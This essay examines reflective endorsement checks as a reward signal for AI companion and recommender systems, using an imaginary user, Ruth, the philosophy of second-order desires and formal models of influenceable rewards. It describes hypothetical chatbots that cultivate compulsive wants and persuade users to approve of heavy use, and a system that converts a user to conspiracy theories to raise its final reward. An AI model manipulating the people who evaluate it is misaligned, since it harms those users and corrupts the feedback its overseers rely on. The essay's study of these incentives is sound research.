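# Reflective endorsement as a check on wants that AI systems cultivate in their users

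## What the proposal is and the terms it uses

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval, after thinking about it, of one of her own wants or patterns of behaviour. Philosophers use the idea to distinguish the desires a person approves of from those that merely motivate her. More recently, researchers who study AI systems and recommender systems (the software that selects and orders what people see in a feed) have looked for a practical use for it. Developers tune many consumer systems, especially social media feeds, to raise engagement, meaning users' behaviour during use (time spent, clicks, replies and returns). A system tuned this way may make users want to use it more without pleasing them more or serving them better. The proposed remedy is to ask users, when they are not using the system, whether they endorse how they use it, and to include their answers in the reward that shapes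 the system's behaviour.

Ruth, an imaginary user, talks every evening to a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner. She enjoyed the talks in the first month. Now, in the third, she enjoys them less each week, yet she still opens the app at nine and often stays past eleven. When someone asks her about it on a Sunday afternoon, she says she wishes she used it less.

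Researchers already ask real users about this sort of situation. In the survey in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people rate whether they spend more time with their companion than they intended, whether they feel an urge to use it more and more, and whether they need more use to get the same pleasure.

Ruth's motivation to use the app no longer matches the pleasure she gets from it. Liking is the pleasure a person gets from having a thing. Wanting is the motivational pull toward it, which cues often trigger and which can grow even when the pleasure does not. The distinction comes from the psychologists Robinson and Berridge, who review its history in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). Some of their early evidence came from rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. The rats never pursued food or any other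 reward, but they still made facial expressions of enjoyment when an experimenter put sugar solution in their mouths. Wanting in this sense differs from the ordinary kind, which is having a goal one could state. On Sunday, Ruth's stated goal is to use the app less, but she still feels the pull at nine o'clock.

Incentive sensitization is a lasting increase in the wanting that cues trigger, produced by repeated exposure. Robinson and Berridge proposed it in 1993 to explain drug addiction in vulnerable people. Ruth's liking has fallen, but sensitization does not require this. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed alcohol use disorder reported more and more wanting while their liking stayed high and stable. Robinson and Berridge also now think that sensitization occurs in some people with behavioural addictions such as compulsive gambling. Extending the idea to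 chatbots needs its own evidence.

Ruth's case does not provide that evidence. Users quoted in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describe turning to chatbots to relieve loneliness or stress as well as for enjoyment, and Ruth may return because even a dull conversation is better than an empty evening. A more modest term is "cultivated want", which means a want that a system has produced or strengthened in its user, whether or not anyone designed it to. Calling Ruth's want cultivated implies nothing about dopamine, but it does imply that the app's behavior is part of the cause, and that she would want the app less if it had behaved differently. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes one way this could happen, in which a therapy chatbot prolongs conversations with emotionally validating replies even where this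 delays progress. The user opens such a chatbot deliberately, but impulse governs how long she stays.

Ruth's remark on Sunday is, strictly, about using the app. She might wish to use it less only because she has to get up early, and still be happy to feel drawn to it. If she also wishes she did not feel drawn to it, she has a second-order desire, a desire about her own desires, of the kind the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made central to his account of the will. A person can reflectively endorse the use without endorsing the want, or the reverse.

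None of this is visible in a usage log. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, imagines a user who stops at a video for twelve seconds, and lists six possible explanations, including that the user enjoyed it, found it merely eye-catching, thought it a waste of time, watched it out of hatred, or looked away to talk to a spouse. Brown also cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who offered people limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Without being paid to do so, 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and still had them in place in the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. The experiment shows that many people want to use their phones less than they do, and a system that learns only from their behaviour cannot detect this.

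### From an answer to a reward

An endorsement check is a question to users, some time after they have used an AI system, about whether they endorse how they used it. Suppose the developer of the system Ruth uses logs a month of her sessions, which total 52 hours over 26 evenings. The developer waits a while, shows her a summary of the log, gives her a few minutes to think, and asks how well this pattern matches her goals. She answers 3 out of 10, which the developer converts to a score of 0.3.

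That one score covers thousands of messages, and many other users will never answer at all. A developer would therefore probably train a second model to predict from a user's log what that user would say if asked. This is established practice for recommender systems. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues found in *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) that builders of large recommenders typically name a concept such as clickbait, collect labels for it from paid workers or from users' behaviour and survey answers, and train a model on the labels. They then use the model's output in training, to decide which new version to launch, or to re-rank items as they serve them.

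In training, the simplest arrangement is a weighted sum:

R = (1 − w)E + wJ

Here E is the engagement score, J is the score from endorsement checks, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The reflective reward is wJ. Real ranking formulas already have roughly this form, and an endorsement score would be one more term in them. For example, a simplified formula that Brown reproduces adds the probability of a like, 3 times the probability of a comment and 10 times the probability of a share, then subtracts 10 times the probability that the item is clickbait.

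The weight w can determine which behaviour training favours. Suppose the chatbot can either open a new topic whenever Ruth starts to say goodnight or let her go. Opening a new topic gives an E of 0.9 and a J of 0.3, while letting her go gives an E of 0.5 and a J of 0.8. With w at 0.2, opening a new topic scores 0.78 and letting her go scores 0.56, so training favours opening a new topic. With w at 0.6, the scores are 0.54 and 0.68, so training favours letting her go. The preference switches at w = 4/9. Below that, the chatbot will behave exactly as it did before in this respect, even though the company can truthfully say that it trains on its users' considered judgments.

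### What the designer has to decide

The wording of the question matters at least as much as the weight. Ruth could honestly give all of the following answers on the same Sunday without contradicting herself.

| Question | Ruth's answer | What training on it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| How satisfied were you with your conversations? | 6 out of 10; the chatbot was kind, if a little dull | Livelier conversations, of any length |
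| Do you regret the time you spent? | Only the nights that ran past midnight | Earlier endings |
| How many hours a week would you like to spend? | Four, against the twelve in the log | Much less use |
| Do you wish to feel drawn to the app as you do? | No | Fewer notifications and other cues, even at the same hours |

A developer who asks only about satisfaction will conclude that Ruth needs a more entertaining companion, but such a companion could well deepen the want she disowns in her last answer. The framing of a single question also matters. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when it was described by its survival rate rather than the equivalent death rate. They conclude that eliciting a preference already affects how it forms. Brown makes a related point with the example of a lawyer who starts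 to want another career only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law. Likewise, Ruth may have had no settled view of her evenings before Sunday.

A washout is a period without use before the user is asked the question. It is easy to confuse with the length of the period under review. Stray and colleagues suggest that users look back over a month, but they do not suggest a month without use. On Sunday afternoon, Ruth had last used the app about sixteen hours earlier. If the pull of the app affects her judgment, a longer washout might help. But she would have to give up something she may rely on, and people willing to do that are unlikely to be typical users.

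Someone also has to ask users whether they endorse their wants. The chatbot could do this itself at no extra cost, but Ruth may not like to tell a companion that she wishes she saw less of it. The company or an outside body could instead send a plain form. A language model could also lead the user through a longer reflection, as in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which uses guided dialogue to help people put their values into words that can then direct an AI system. The paper cites consumer research in which prompts to reflect made people's stated preferences more stable. Stable preferences are useful as a training signal, but a person can be consistently wrong about herself, and an interviewer that is rewarded based on the answers has an incentive to ask leading questions.

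### Where the idea comes from

Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) set out most of these difficulties in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, a comic dialogue. The executives of a fictional company meet to choose a metric to optimise in their product, which suggests to three billion people what to do next. Randy, a libertarian, would keep engagement as the metric and correct it by occasionally asking users whether they are doing what they most want to be doing. He is confident that an addicted user would answer no, but Ruth might well answer yes if asked at ten in the evening, in the middle of a conversation.

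Harald, a user researcher, proposes something close to the endorsement check. Each user would review a timeline of past activity and rate from 1 to 10 how well each item matches what her ideal self would do, and the system would learn to reduce her regret. Randy objects that it is disrespectful to override what people want now for the sake of an inferred ideal. Nichola, the company's ethicist, argues instead that regret is a poor guide. A person might have regretted another life even more, and a person without regrets may not appreciate what she missed. The second point applies directly to cultivated wants, because a system that narrowed its user's idea of a good evening would also remove her grounds for regret. Nichola would rather rely on the judgments of similar users with more life experience, or on expert accounts of the good life. Randy finds the appeal to experts absurd.

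The meeting reaches no decision. Lyngs and colleagues themselves see few decisive arguments for any one metric, but they think equating preference with clicks or time spent is clearly worse than the alternatives. They would let users choose how a system infers what they want.

The "regret test," which is similar to Harald's metric, comes from Nir Eyal, who writes about habit-forming products. In *Ask a Behavioral Scientist*, Eyal says a company should ask a representative sample of people whether they would still take an action if they knew everything the designer knows. If they would regret it, the company should not build the feature. He adds that companies could repeat the test regularly.

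Three years after the dialogue, Stray and colleagues brought the idea into work on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system act on the values of the people it serves. They argued that informed, deliberative and perhaps retrospective evaluations are of higher quality than immediate ones, and noted that many people watch more television than they endorse when they look back. They suggested showing users a summary of the past month's recommendations and usage, asking them to reflect on it, and having them rate how happy they are with it or how well it matches their goals. They did not report testing this, and they described the regret test as a version of the same idea.

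The monthly summary differs from Eyal's main version, which relies on foresight and can be put to people who have never used the product. The product can't have cultivated any wants in those people, but they have to imagine what using it is like. The monthly summary goes to people who know the product from experience, though it may have changed them during the month.

### Two hypotheses

Kanwal and Tran state the difficulty formally by treating reflective endorsement as a constraint. A system's policy is admissible only if the person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by the preferences she has at the end, stays below a set tolerance. But the interaction has helped form those final preferences, and an endorsement check alone doesn't limit how far or how fast a system may shift a person's preferences. Kanwal and Tran therefore add a separate limit on that shift, measured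 against what would have happened under some baseline policy.

Suppose the chatbot keeps opening new topics at bedtime and, over the weeks, also tells Ruth that their long talks are what keeps her well. If she comes to believe it, her Sunday score for these evenings rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the same as for the evenings when it let her go. Keeping her talking then earns a higher weighted sum than letting her go at every w below 1. The developer cannot fix this by raising w, because the formula gives the same credit whether Ruth's pattern of use improves or she becomes more content with it. Such a reward creates an influence incentive, a reason for the system to change the person whose evaluations set the reward.

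One hypothesis is that the cultivated want that brings Ruth back at nine does not determine what she thinks on a Sunday afternoon, so a reward that gives enough weight to her Sunday answers will produce a chatbot whose use she can endorse. The rival hypothesis is that the check only shifts the target of manipulation from her urge to pick up the phone to her later reflection on it. Both could be true of the same system at different times, because her answers might be independent of the chatbot's influence until its training begins to depend on them.

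## Philosophical arguments on whether endorsing a want makes it one's own

If the chatbot persuades Ruth that their long talks keep her well, it has helped produce both her urge to open the app at nine and her Sunday "yes". Some philosophers would still say that her approval makes the want her own. Others would say that approval the chatbot helped produce does not settle whether the want is hers. This disagreement is part of a debate about free will and personal autonomy (roughly, governing one's own life) that predates chatbots, and a developer who trains a system on endorsement checks takes a side in it.

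### Frankfurt's three addicts

Much of the debate goes back to Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which distinguishes first-order desires to do something, such as open an app, from second-order desires, which are about other desires. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves a person to act her will, and she has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be her will. Not every second-order desire is a volition. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, yet be determined never to take it. A researcher who studies companion apps could likewise want to feel drawn to one without wanting to act on that feeling. If a developer asked her only whether she likes feeling drawn to the app, her "yes" would count as approval of a habit she has no intention of forming.

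Frankfurt illustrates the theory with three drug addicts who have the same physiological addiction and who all give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and struggles against it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he sides with the desire to refrain, so he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade. The wanton has no second-order volitions. He may plan cleverly how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants the craving to move him. Frankfurt counts animals and small children as wantons, and he thinks that adults sometimes act wantonly too.

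The unwilling addict would say he does not endorse his drug use, and the willing addict would say he does. The wanton has no view on the matter, but he could still rate his endorsement from 1 to 10, probably based on how pleasant his last dose was. A developer who saw only the scores would mistake his satisfaction for endorsement. An option such as "I have never thought about it" would identify some users like him, but not those who form a view on the spot when asked.

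In Frankfurt's view, the willing addict takes the drug freely because he acts on the desire he wants to act on. But his will is not free, since the craving would move him whether he approved or not. A user who sincerely endorses her evenings with an AI companion may be just as unable to give them up. Frankfurt also sets no standard for how people form second-order volitions. They can form them on a whim, without serious thought, and they can deceive themselves about their second-order desires. A developer who shows Ruth a month's log and gives her time to think is therefore asking for more than a second-order volition.

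### Where the authority of approval comes from

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects to this account on the ground that a second-order volition is itself a desire. If Ruth wants to open the app and also wants that desire not to move her, the second desire adds to the conflict, and being about another desire does not explain why it should be more her own. She might care as little about which of her second-order desires wins as the wanton cares about which of his cravings does. A third-order desire would only move the problem up a level. Frankfurt had anticipated this and replied that a decisive commitment to a first-order desire "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question open. Watson calls that reply arbitrary, because a person's refusal to go higher does not explain why the level at which she stopped has authority.

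Watson replaces levels of desire with a distinction between desiring a thing and valuing it, which means judging it good or worth doing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet while seeing nothing good about doing so. More often a person values what she desires, but less than the strength of her desire would suggest, which is probably Ruth's position. For Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles that she would say, in "a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", make up a good and defensible life. He thinks that people who deliberate usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they want to act on. On this view, the developer should ask Ruth whether this is a good way to spend her evenings. Her wishes about her own desires would follow from her answer.

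Some desires temporarily affect a person's evaluations, so that she thinks their object worthwhile only while she feels them, and regrets it later. This is a philosophical reason to ask a user whether she endorses a want at a calm moment when she isn't using the system, although only studies of people with strong cravings can show whether distance restores their judgment. Watson's examples also give a reason not to wait too long. People value dining partly because they get hungry, and most would feel they had lost something if insipid capsules did away with hunger. Someone who has never craved tobacco finds smoking incomprehensible. Similarly, a user who no longer feels any pull toward her AI companion may fail to see what was good about the evenings she spent with it, so a long break could bias her toward answering "no".

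In his later work, Frankfurt tries to explain why stopping at a particular endorsement need not be arbitrary. Christman's survey of the debate, *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988), reports that by 1987 Frankfurt held that an endorsement is decisive if the person makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would require her to change her mind. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare mention his example of a person who repeatedly checks a sum. At some point she commits to an answer, and her confidence that another check would agree is reason enough to stop. Frankfurt also came to rely on wholeheartedness, the absence of unresolved conflict in a person's will. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters questions how far these additions solve the problem.

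In Frankfurt's later theory, according to notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, identifying with a desire means accepting it, which a person can do without endorsing it. In Frankfurt's *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), people make an attitude their own by consenting to it, whether with approval or "in weary resignation." If Ruth sighs that she is simply someone who talks to a chatbot at night, the want is hers by this standard, even if she rates her evenings 3 out of 10. So a low score on an endorsement check shows that a user disapproves of her use, but not that she regards the want as alien.

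### Approval that someone else produced

Frankfurt judges whether a want is a person's own by the attitudes she has now. Friedman (1986), in *Autonomy and the Split-Level Self*, objects that upbringing can shape a person's higher-order attitudes as thoroughly as her impulses. In Christman's summary, a woman hates washing the dishes but makes herself do it on a principle she learned from an oppressive upbringing. Her second-order volition favours the desire to do her duty, but her resentment seems closer to what she is really like. A related objection concerns a woman whose upbringing has left her with no resentment and who fully approves of a subservient life. She passes Frankfurt's test because her upbringing shaped both her desires and her attitudes towards them.

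Friedman's argument gives a developer a reason to look at evidence other than a user's approval. If the chatbot has convinced Ruth that the talks are good for her, her boredom at half past ten and her three attempts to say goodnight may show what she herself wants better than what she says on Sunday. The developer's log already contains those attempts.

Alfred Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995) gives an example in which autonomy seems to depend on how a person acquired her values. Ann, a philosopher, works very long hours because of values she has developed over her life. Beth, an equally talented colleague, has other priorities until brainwashers secretly give her values like Ann's. The two women are now alike in everything that Frankfurt's theory considers, including how wholeheartedly they endorse their desires. Yet Beth seems less autonomous, and the difference must lie in how each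 acquired her values. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes one common explanation, that the manipulator bypassed the victim's capacities for control over her own mental life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Mele also holds that an autonomous agent must be able to reflect critically on her desires and change them in light of that reflection.

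A decisive endorsement offers no protection against this kind of interference. Christman imagines a hypnotist who implants a desire in someone, along with an instruction to keep identifying with it even after she learns of the hypnosis. Telling the user how the system influenced her and then asking again is therefore a sensible but limited addition to the endorsement check. The developer learns something if she changes her answer, but if she doesn't, the developer can't tell whether she has good reasons or was thoroughly influenced.

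A chatbot's influence is rarely as complete as that of the hypnotists and brainwashers in these examples, who replace a person's attitudes without giving her reasons. A companion chatbot works over months, partly by making claims that she can consider and reject. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that few philosophers have connected such ordinary manipulation with the total kind. If the chatbot tells Ruth that she sleeps better after they talk, and she thinks about it and agrees, it is not obvious that the chatbot has bypassed her judgment, even if the claim is false.

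### Asking about the history of a want

Christman answers the problem of manufactured approval by directing reflection at how a desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's 1991 conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by Default*, considers this historical component a crucial advance.

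These conditions suggest a different endorsement check from the monthly summary that Stray and colleagues proposed, which would show Ruth how much she had used the app. To apply Christman's test, the developer would have to show her how the app had acted on her, for instance that on 19 of 26 evenings it opened a new topic just after she started to say goodnight. The developer would then ask whether she would have gone along with this if she had noticed it happening. Eyal's regret test, in which people answer knowing what the designer knows, comes closer to this than the monthly summary does.

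Christman's condition concerns whether Ruth would have resisted while the want was developing, and her answer now may differ from the one she would have given then. By the sixth month she may hear about the 19 evenings and find it touching that the app kept her company. The developer has only her present answer unless it also asked her at the start, before the app had much time to change her, whether she would accept this way of keeping her talking. Mele raises a similar worry about rationality. Christman's conditions require a person to be rational only when reflecting on how the desire developed, so someone could meet that requirement and still be irrational about the desire today. In correspondence with Mele, Christman agreed that he wanted to require present rationality too.

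Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, concedes two further difficulties. First, irrelevant accidents can affect what a person would have done, so Ruth's resistance might have depended on whether she had quarrelled with her sister that week. Second, a person can judge a desire differently from its origin. Christman's example is loving to play the piano while hating his teacher's techniques. Ruth could likewise resent the late-night prompts and still value a companion that got her through a bad winter. If the developer took her objection to the method as an objection to the want, it might take away something she values.

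The philosopher Jon Elster's work on sour grapes shows that a want can lose its authority even when no one has manipulated the person who has it. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Christman reports that Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which a person deliberately reshapes her desires to fit limited possibilities. The fox and the planner both end up content with what they can have, but only the planner's change is consistent with autonomy.

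Suppose Ruth has spent her evenings at home with a chatbot for six months, and her friends have stopped calling. The chatbot has told her nothing false. She approves of her evenings because talking to it is the best option she has left, and she no longer thinks much of company. Her approval could be sincere, and reasonable given her options, even though the app has made her life worse. A developer who asked only about the past month would miss this, but could detect it by asking her to compare her evenings with those of a year ago, or by checking whether her answer changes when somebody invites her out.

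### What each account implies for Ruth's approval

Suppose Ruth now answers "yes" without hesitation, and the chatbot helped produce both the want and the answer. The accounts differ on whether her approval makes the want her own.

| Account | What makes a want one's own | Ruth's "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 1971 | A second-order volition in its favour | Binding |
| Frankfurt, later work | Acceptance of it, whatever its cause | Binding |
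| Watson | Her own judgment that its object is worthwhile | Binding if she has really come to value the talks |
| Friedman | Not higher-order approval as such | Not binding; her boredom may count for more |
| Mele, 1995 | Critical reflection, and a history that did not bypass it | Not binding if the chatbot got round her judgment |
| Christman | No resistance to the process that formed it, actual or hypothetical | Not binding if she would have resisted |
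| Elster | A source other than unplanned adjustment to what is available | Not binding if she approves only because other options have gone |

Frankfurt accepts that a want's history is irrelevant to whether it is one's own. Aristotle thought that people are responsible for their characters because they have helped to cause them. Frankfurt replies that what counts is a person's current effort to define and manage herself, not "the story of how we came to be" where we are. He has a point, because nobody chooses the influences that first shape her, and if every outside cause disqualified a want, nobody would have any wants of her own. Christman's condition avoids that result by excluding only the influences a person would have resisted, but it makes the verdict on Ruth depend on a hypothetical fact about her that no one can observe.

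For Watson, a person's judgment about what to do depends on both her values and her factual beliefs, so it matters which of these the chatbot changed. If Ruth approves of the talks because she wrongly believes that they improve her sleep, her values are intact and a sleep diary could change her mind. If the chatbot has changed her idea of a good life, correction is much harder, because she can criticise some of her values only from the standpoint of others, and Watson argues that she cannot dissociate herself from all of them at once.

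Even where Ruth's approval makes the want her own, it does not justify rewarding the chatbot. Frankfurt's theory concerns whose want it is and who is responsible for acting on it. In a footnote to his 1971 paper, Frankfurt considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately addicted. He argues that both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment are each fully responsible for the light going on. By the same reasoning, Ruth's evenings could be her own while the company was also fully responsible for them. The developer needs to know whether the system serves her, and approval that the system itself produced is poor evidence of that, even if the want is hers.

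### Using the check as a veto

A developer might respond by treating "yes" and "no" differently. A system that profits from use has no reason to make users disown the want, so a user who says "no" is going against the pressure on her. Her answer may be more credible for that reason, like a witness's admission that harms his own case. A "yes" could come from her own judgment or from the pressure. On this argument, the check should work as a veto. A "no" would stop the behaviour in question, such as opening new topics at bedtime, but a "yes" would give the system nothing extra.

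Simple algebra shows when the argument holds. Suppose each user has a would-be answer, the one they would give if nothing distorted it. Let *a* be the share of would-be "no" users whom the system turns to "yes", and let *b* be the share of would-be "yes" users who say "no" for an unrelated reason, such as guilt. A would-be "no" user is then (1 − *a*)/*b* times as likely to say "no" as a would-be "yes" user. The matching ratio for a "yes" is (1 − *b*)/*a*. A larger ratio means the answer is stronger evidence. If *a* and *b* are both below one half, a "no" is stronger evidence than a "yes" exactly when the system changes a larger share of answers than the unrelated reasons do (*a* > *b*).

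With invented figures of 40 per cent for *a* and 10 per cent for *b*, the ratio is 6 for a "no" and 2.25 for a "yes". If guilt also changed 40 per cent of answers, both ratios would be 1.5, and a "no" would be no stronger evidence than a "yes". The veto would also fail against a very persuasive system. Suppose that 40 users in 100 would object on their own, that the system persuades 90 per cent of them not to, and that guilt still changes the answers of 10 per cent of the other 60. Ten users now say "no", four because they object and six out of guilt. Both ratios are then 1, so neither answer is evidence. A veto is therefore most useful against a system that influences its users' judgments moderately.

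Guilt could well be common. Watson points out that people often express attitudes absorbed from their upbringing in the language of values ("divorce is wicked") and feel guilty when they act against them, even when their own judgment differs. A person with a puritan upbringing may think sexual pleasure worthwhile and still feel inhibited about it. Ruth may have grown up believing that evenings are for useful work, or that only pathetic people talk to machines. Her "no" would then resemble the principle that makes Friedman's reluctant housewife wash the dishes. Reflection may itself add to the objections, since Frankfurt observes that looking at ourselves often leaves us chagrined and dissatisfied. Some users will also disown a harmless pleasure to look sensible to whoever reads the form.

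Watson's distinctions can help tell guilt from judgment. A celibate who has weighed the matter can admit that he gives up something good, but a man who thinks his sexual desires are the devil's work sees no loss in abstaining. The developer could ask Ruth what she would miss if she stopped. If she names nothing, despite having enjoyed the first month, her "no" may come more from shame than from weighing up her evenings. Watson also argues that a person does not really hold a value if it would never incline her to act in suitable circumstances. The developer could offer Ruth an easy way to switch off the bedtime prompts and see whether she uses it. This test is imperfect, because guilt also moves people to act and a strong craving can stop them. It still separates a settled objection from a passing remark better than a second questionnaire would.

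A mistaken "no" also does less harm than a mistaken "yes", which favours giving users a veto, provided that it removes only the pressure. If Ruth says "no" out of guilt, she loses a few prompts and can still open the app whenever she likes. If a system is rewarded for a "yes" that it manufactured, it goes on strengthening the want. The balance changes if the developer restricts her access or applies some users' objections to everyone. Christman distinguishes a person's actual capacity to govern herself from her right to have others respect it. Parents who secretly buy their adolescent daughter's clothes and car, and so pre-empt her choices, violate the right even if they leave the capacity intact. A company that locked Ruth out because of one Sunday answer would treat her in much the same way.

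Even with a veto, the chatbot has an incentive to influence Ruth's answers. Suppose again that opening a new topic scores 0.9 for engagement and letting her go scores 0.5. While she objects, the veto blocks new topics and the chatbot gets 0.5. If it talks her out of her objection, it gets 0.9. The veto removes only the reward for turning a lukewarm "yes" into an enthusiastic one. A developer could weaken the remaining incentive by keeping the answers out of training and using them only to decide whether to release or withdraw a feature, which is closer to how Eyal intended his regret test to work.

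## Formal models of a system rewarded for its users' later judgments

Whether an AI system gains by changing its user's mind depends on which of the user's standards determine its reward. The reward could use the standards she had before she started using the system, those she has while using it, or those she has when she looks back. An endorsement check uses the last of these. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model in which the designer must make this choice explicitly, and worked out what a perfectly optimised system would do under each option.

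### A reward that changes with the person

A Markov decision process is the standard description of an agent that acts step by step to collect reward, and in it the same event always earns the same reward. Carroll and colleagues extend it by letting the reward change with the person, and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It consists of the states of the world (S), the cognitive states of the person (Θ), the actions open to the AI system (A), the probabilities of the next state of the world and of the person after each action (T), and a separate reward function for each cognitive state (Rθ).

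In Ruth's case, the state of the world might include the hour and whether a conversation is open, and the actions might be to open a new topic or say goodnight. Her cognitive state, θ, includes everything about her that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. If the chatbot convinces her that she sleeps better after they talk, θ changes even if her values don't. The model therefore doesn't separate changes in belief from changes in value, a distinction that mattered a great deal to Watson. Carroll and colleagues would like to model the two separately, but they doubt that existing methods of learning rewards from human feedback can reliably separate them.

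Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same evening can have different values in different states. Let r(θ, t) be the value that a person in cognitive state θ puts on what happens at step t. The system maximises the expected sum of these values over a horizon of H steps, and the designer has to decide which θ to use in that sum.

| Objective | Sum over t = 0 to H − 1 | Whose standards apply to every step |
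|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t) | The person's at that step |
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, t) | The person's at the start |
| Final reward | Σ r(θ_H, t) | The person's at the end |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(θ∗, t) | Those of one version of the person whom the designer treats as authoritative |

Training on engagement comes close to real-time reward, because a click or a reply reflects the user's state at that moment. A monthly endorsement check comes closest to final reward, because Ruth judges all 26 evenings by the standards she holds on Sunday. Final reward is attractive because people often understand what they want better after the event. But according to Carroll and colleagues, it gives a system "carte blanche" to influence the person. They think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings already resembles final reward, because a rater compares two answers after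 reading them, when each may already have influenced her.

### Why looking back rewards influence

The main example has a single user, Bob. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy theories, which make him a believer, or does nothing, which keeps him in his original state or returns him to it. Bob evaluates each action differently depending on which of these two cognitive states he is in.

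| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Value to Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Under real-time reward, the first exposure earns −100, because the original Bob evaluates it, but each later one earns 100. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns 0 in total and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the system converts him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for deterministic cases in which the person has only two cognitive states and influence is permanent. If the long-run average reward after the influence exceeds the best average without it, every optimal policy will influence the person once the horizon is long enough, however much reward is lost at first.

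A system that maximizes final reward will convert Bob to conspiracy theories even at a horizon of one step. If it shows him the theories, he ends as a believer and values that step at 100. If it does nothing, his views don't change and he values the step at 10. The original Bob would have valued being shown the theories at −100, but final reward leaves that value out. The advantage of converting him grows over longer horizons, because every step counts for 100 instead of 10.

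Adding a washout, a period when the system must do nothing before anyone asks Bob for his judgment, changes this result. After one idle step, Bob reverts to his original self, who values the exposure at −100, so the system does better to leave him alone. This works because the influence in the example vanishes as soon as the system stops. If the conversion were permanent, no washout would help, however long. Real influence presumably fades at different rates in different people, and training on answers given after a long washout would favour whatever kinds of persuasion last longest.

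The paper has a second example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she is energised she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people who side with the original Bob would side with the energised Diana, so always trusting the original person does not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no general formula applied to the numbers could give the intuitively right answer in both cases. Christman and Mele would look for the difference in how each change came about, which the rewards do not include.

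Final reward can favour influence that every version of the person opposes. In one example, the person in her ordinary state gives inaction 5 and influence 0, and in her influenced state she gives them 25 and 20. Both versions prefer inaction by the same margin. The paper shows that real-time reward still favours influence at every step but the last, because the influenced person gives everything higher scores. Final reward also favours influence, by 20 to 5 over a single step. In Ruth's case, a chatbot could put her in such a good mood before each check that she marks generously. A developer could guard against this by asking her to compare two months instead of scoring one, since both versions of the person in the example would choose inaction. Comparison would not help with Bob, because his ranking of the two actions reverses.

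### Adding engagement

An endorsement check would probably be only one part of a commercial system's reward. In this invented example, the reward is the weighted sum R = (1 − w)E + wJ, with E and J each scored out of 10. The developer's chatbot can treat Ruth in three ways. Plain service means having useful conversations that end when she wants them to. Cultivation means strengthening her want by raising topics late and sending notifications. Persuasion means cultivating the want and also convincing her that the long evenings are good for her.

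| What the chatbot does | E | J | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain service | 4 | 6 | 4 + 2w |
| Cultivation | 9 | 2 | 9 − 7w |
| Persuasion | 8 | 7 | 8 − w |

The check works if persuasion is impossible. Plain service then earns more reward than cultivation when 4 + 2w > 9 − 7w, or w > 5/9, so a developer who sets w at 0.6 gets a chatbot that lets Ruth go to bed.

If persuasion is possible, plain service never wins. It would need 4 + 2w > 8 − w, and so w > 4/3, but w cannot be more than 1. Even at w = 1, where the developer ignores engagement completely, plain service scores 6 and persuasion scores 7. Cultivation still wins while w is below 1/6, and persuasion wins above that. So if a developer starts from pure engagement and raises w to 0.6, the chatbot still cultivates Ruth's want, and it is now also rewarded for talking her out of her objection, which was the most likely thing to make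 her stop.

This result depends heavily on Ruth's score of 7 after persuasion. If J is the score after persuasion, then for J between about 3 and 6, plain service wins when the weight w exceeds 4/(10 − J), which is 2/3 for a score of 4 and 4/5 for a score of 5. At 6 or more, no weight is enough. Whether an endorsement check protects users therefore depends on whether a system can get them to approve of heavy use as warmly as they would approve of good service. The model does not show whether a system can do this, or whether training would lead a system to the persuasive option. The question about training requires experiments on trained models.

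By the same arithmetic, whether plain service can win depends on how much of the persuasion's effect fades during a washout. Persuasion raises Ruth's score for heavy use by 5 points, from 2 to 7. If half of that effect has faded by the time someone asks her, J is 4.5 and plain service wins when the weight is above about 0.73. If only a fifth has faded, J is 6 and plain service cannot win at any weight.

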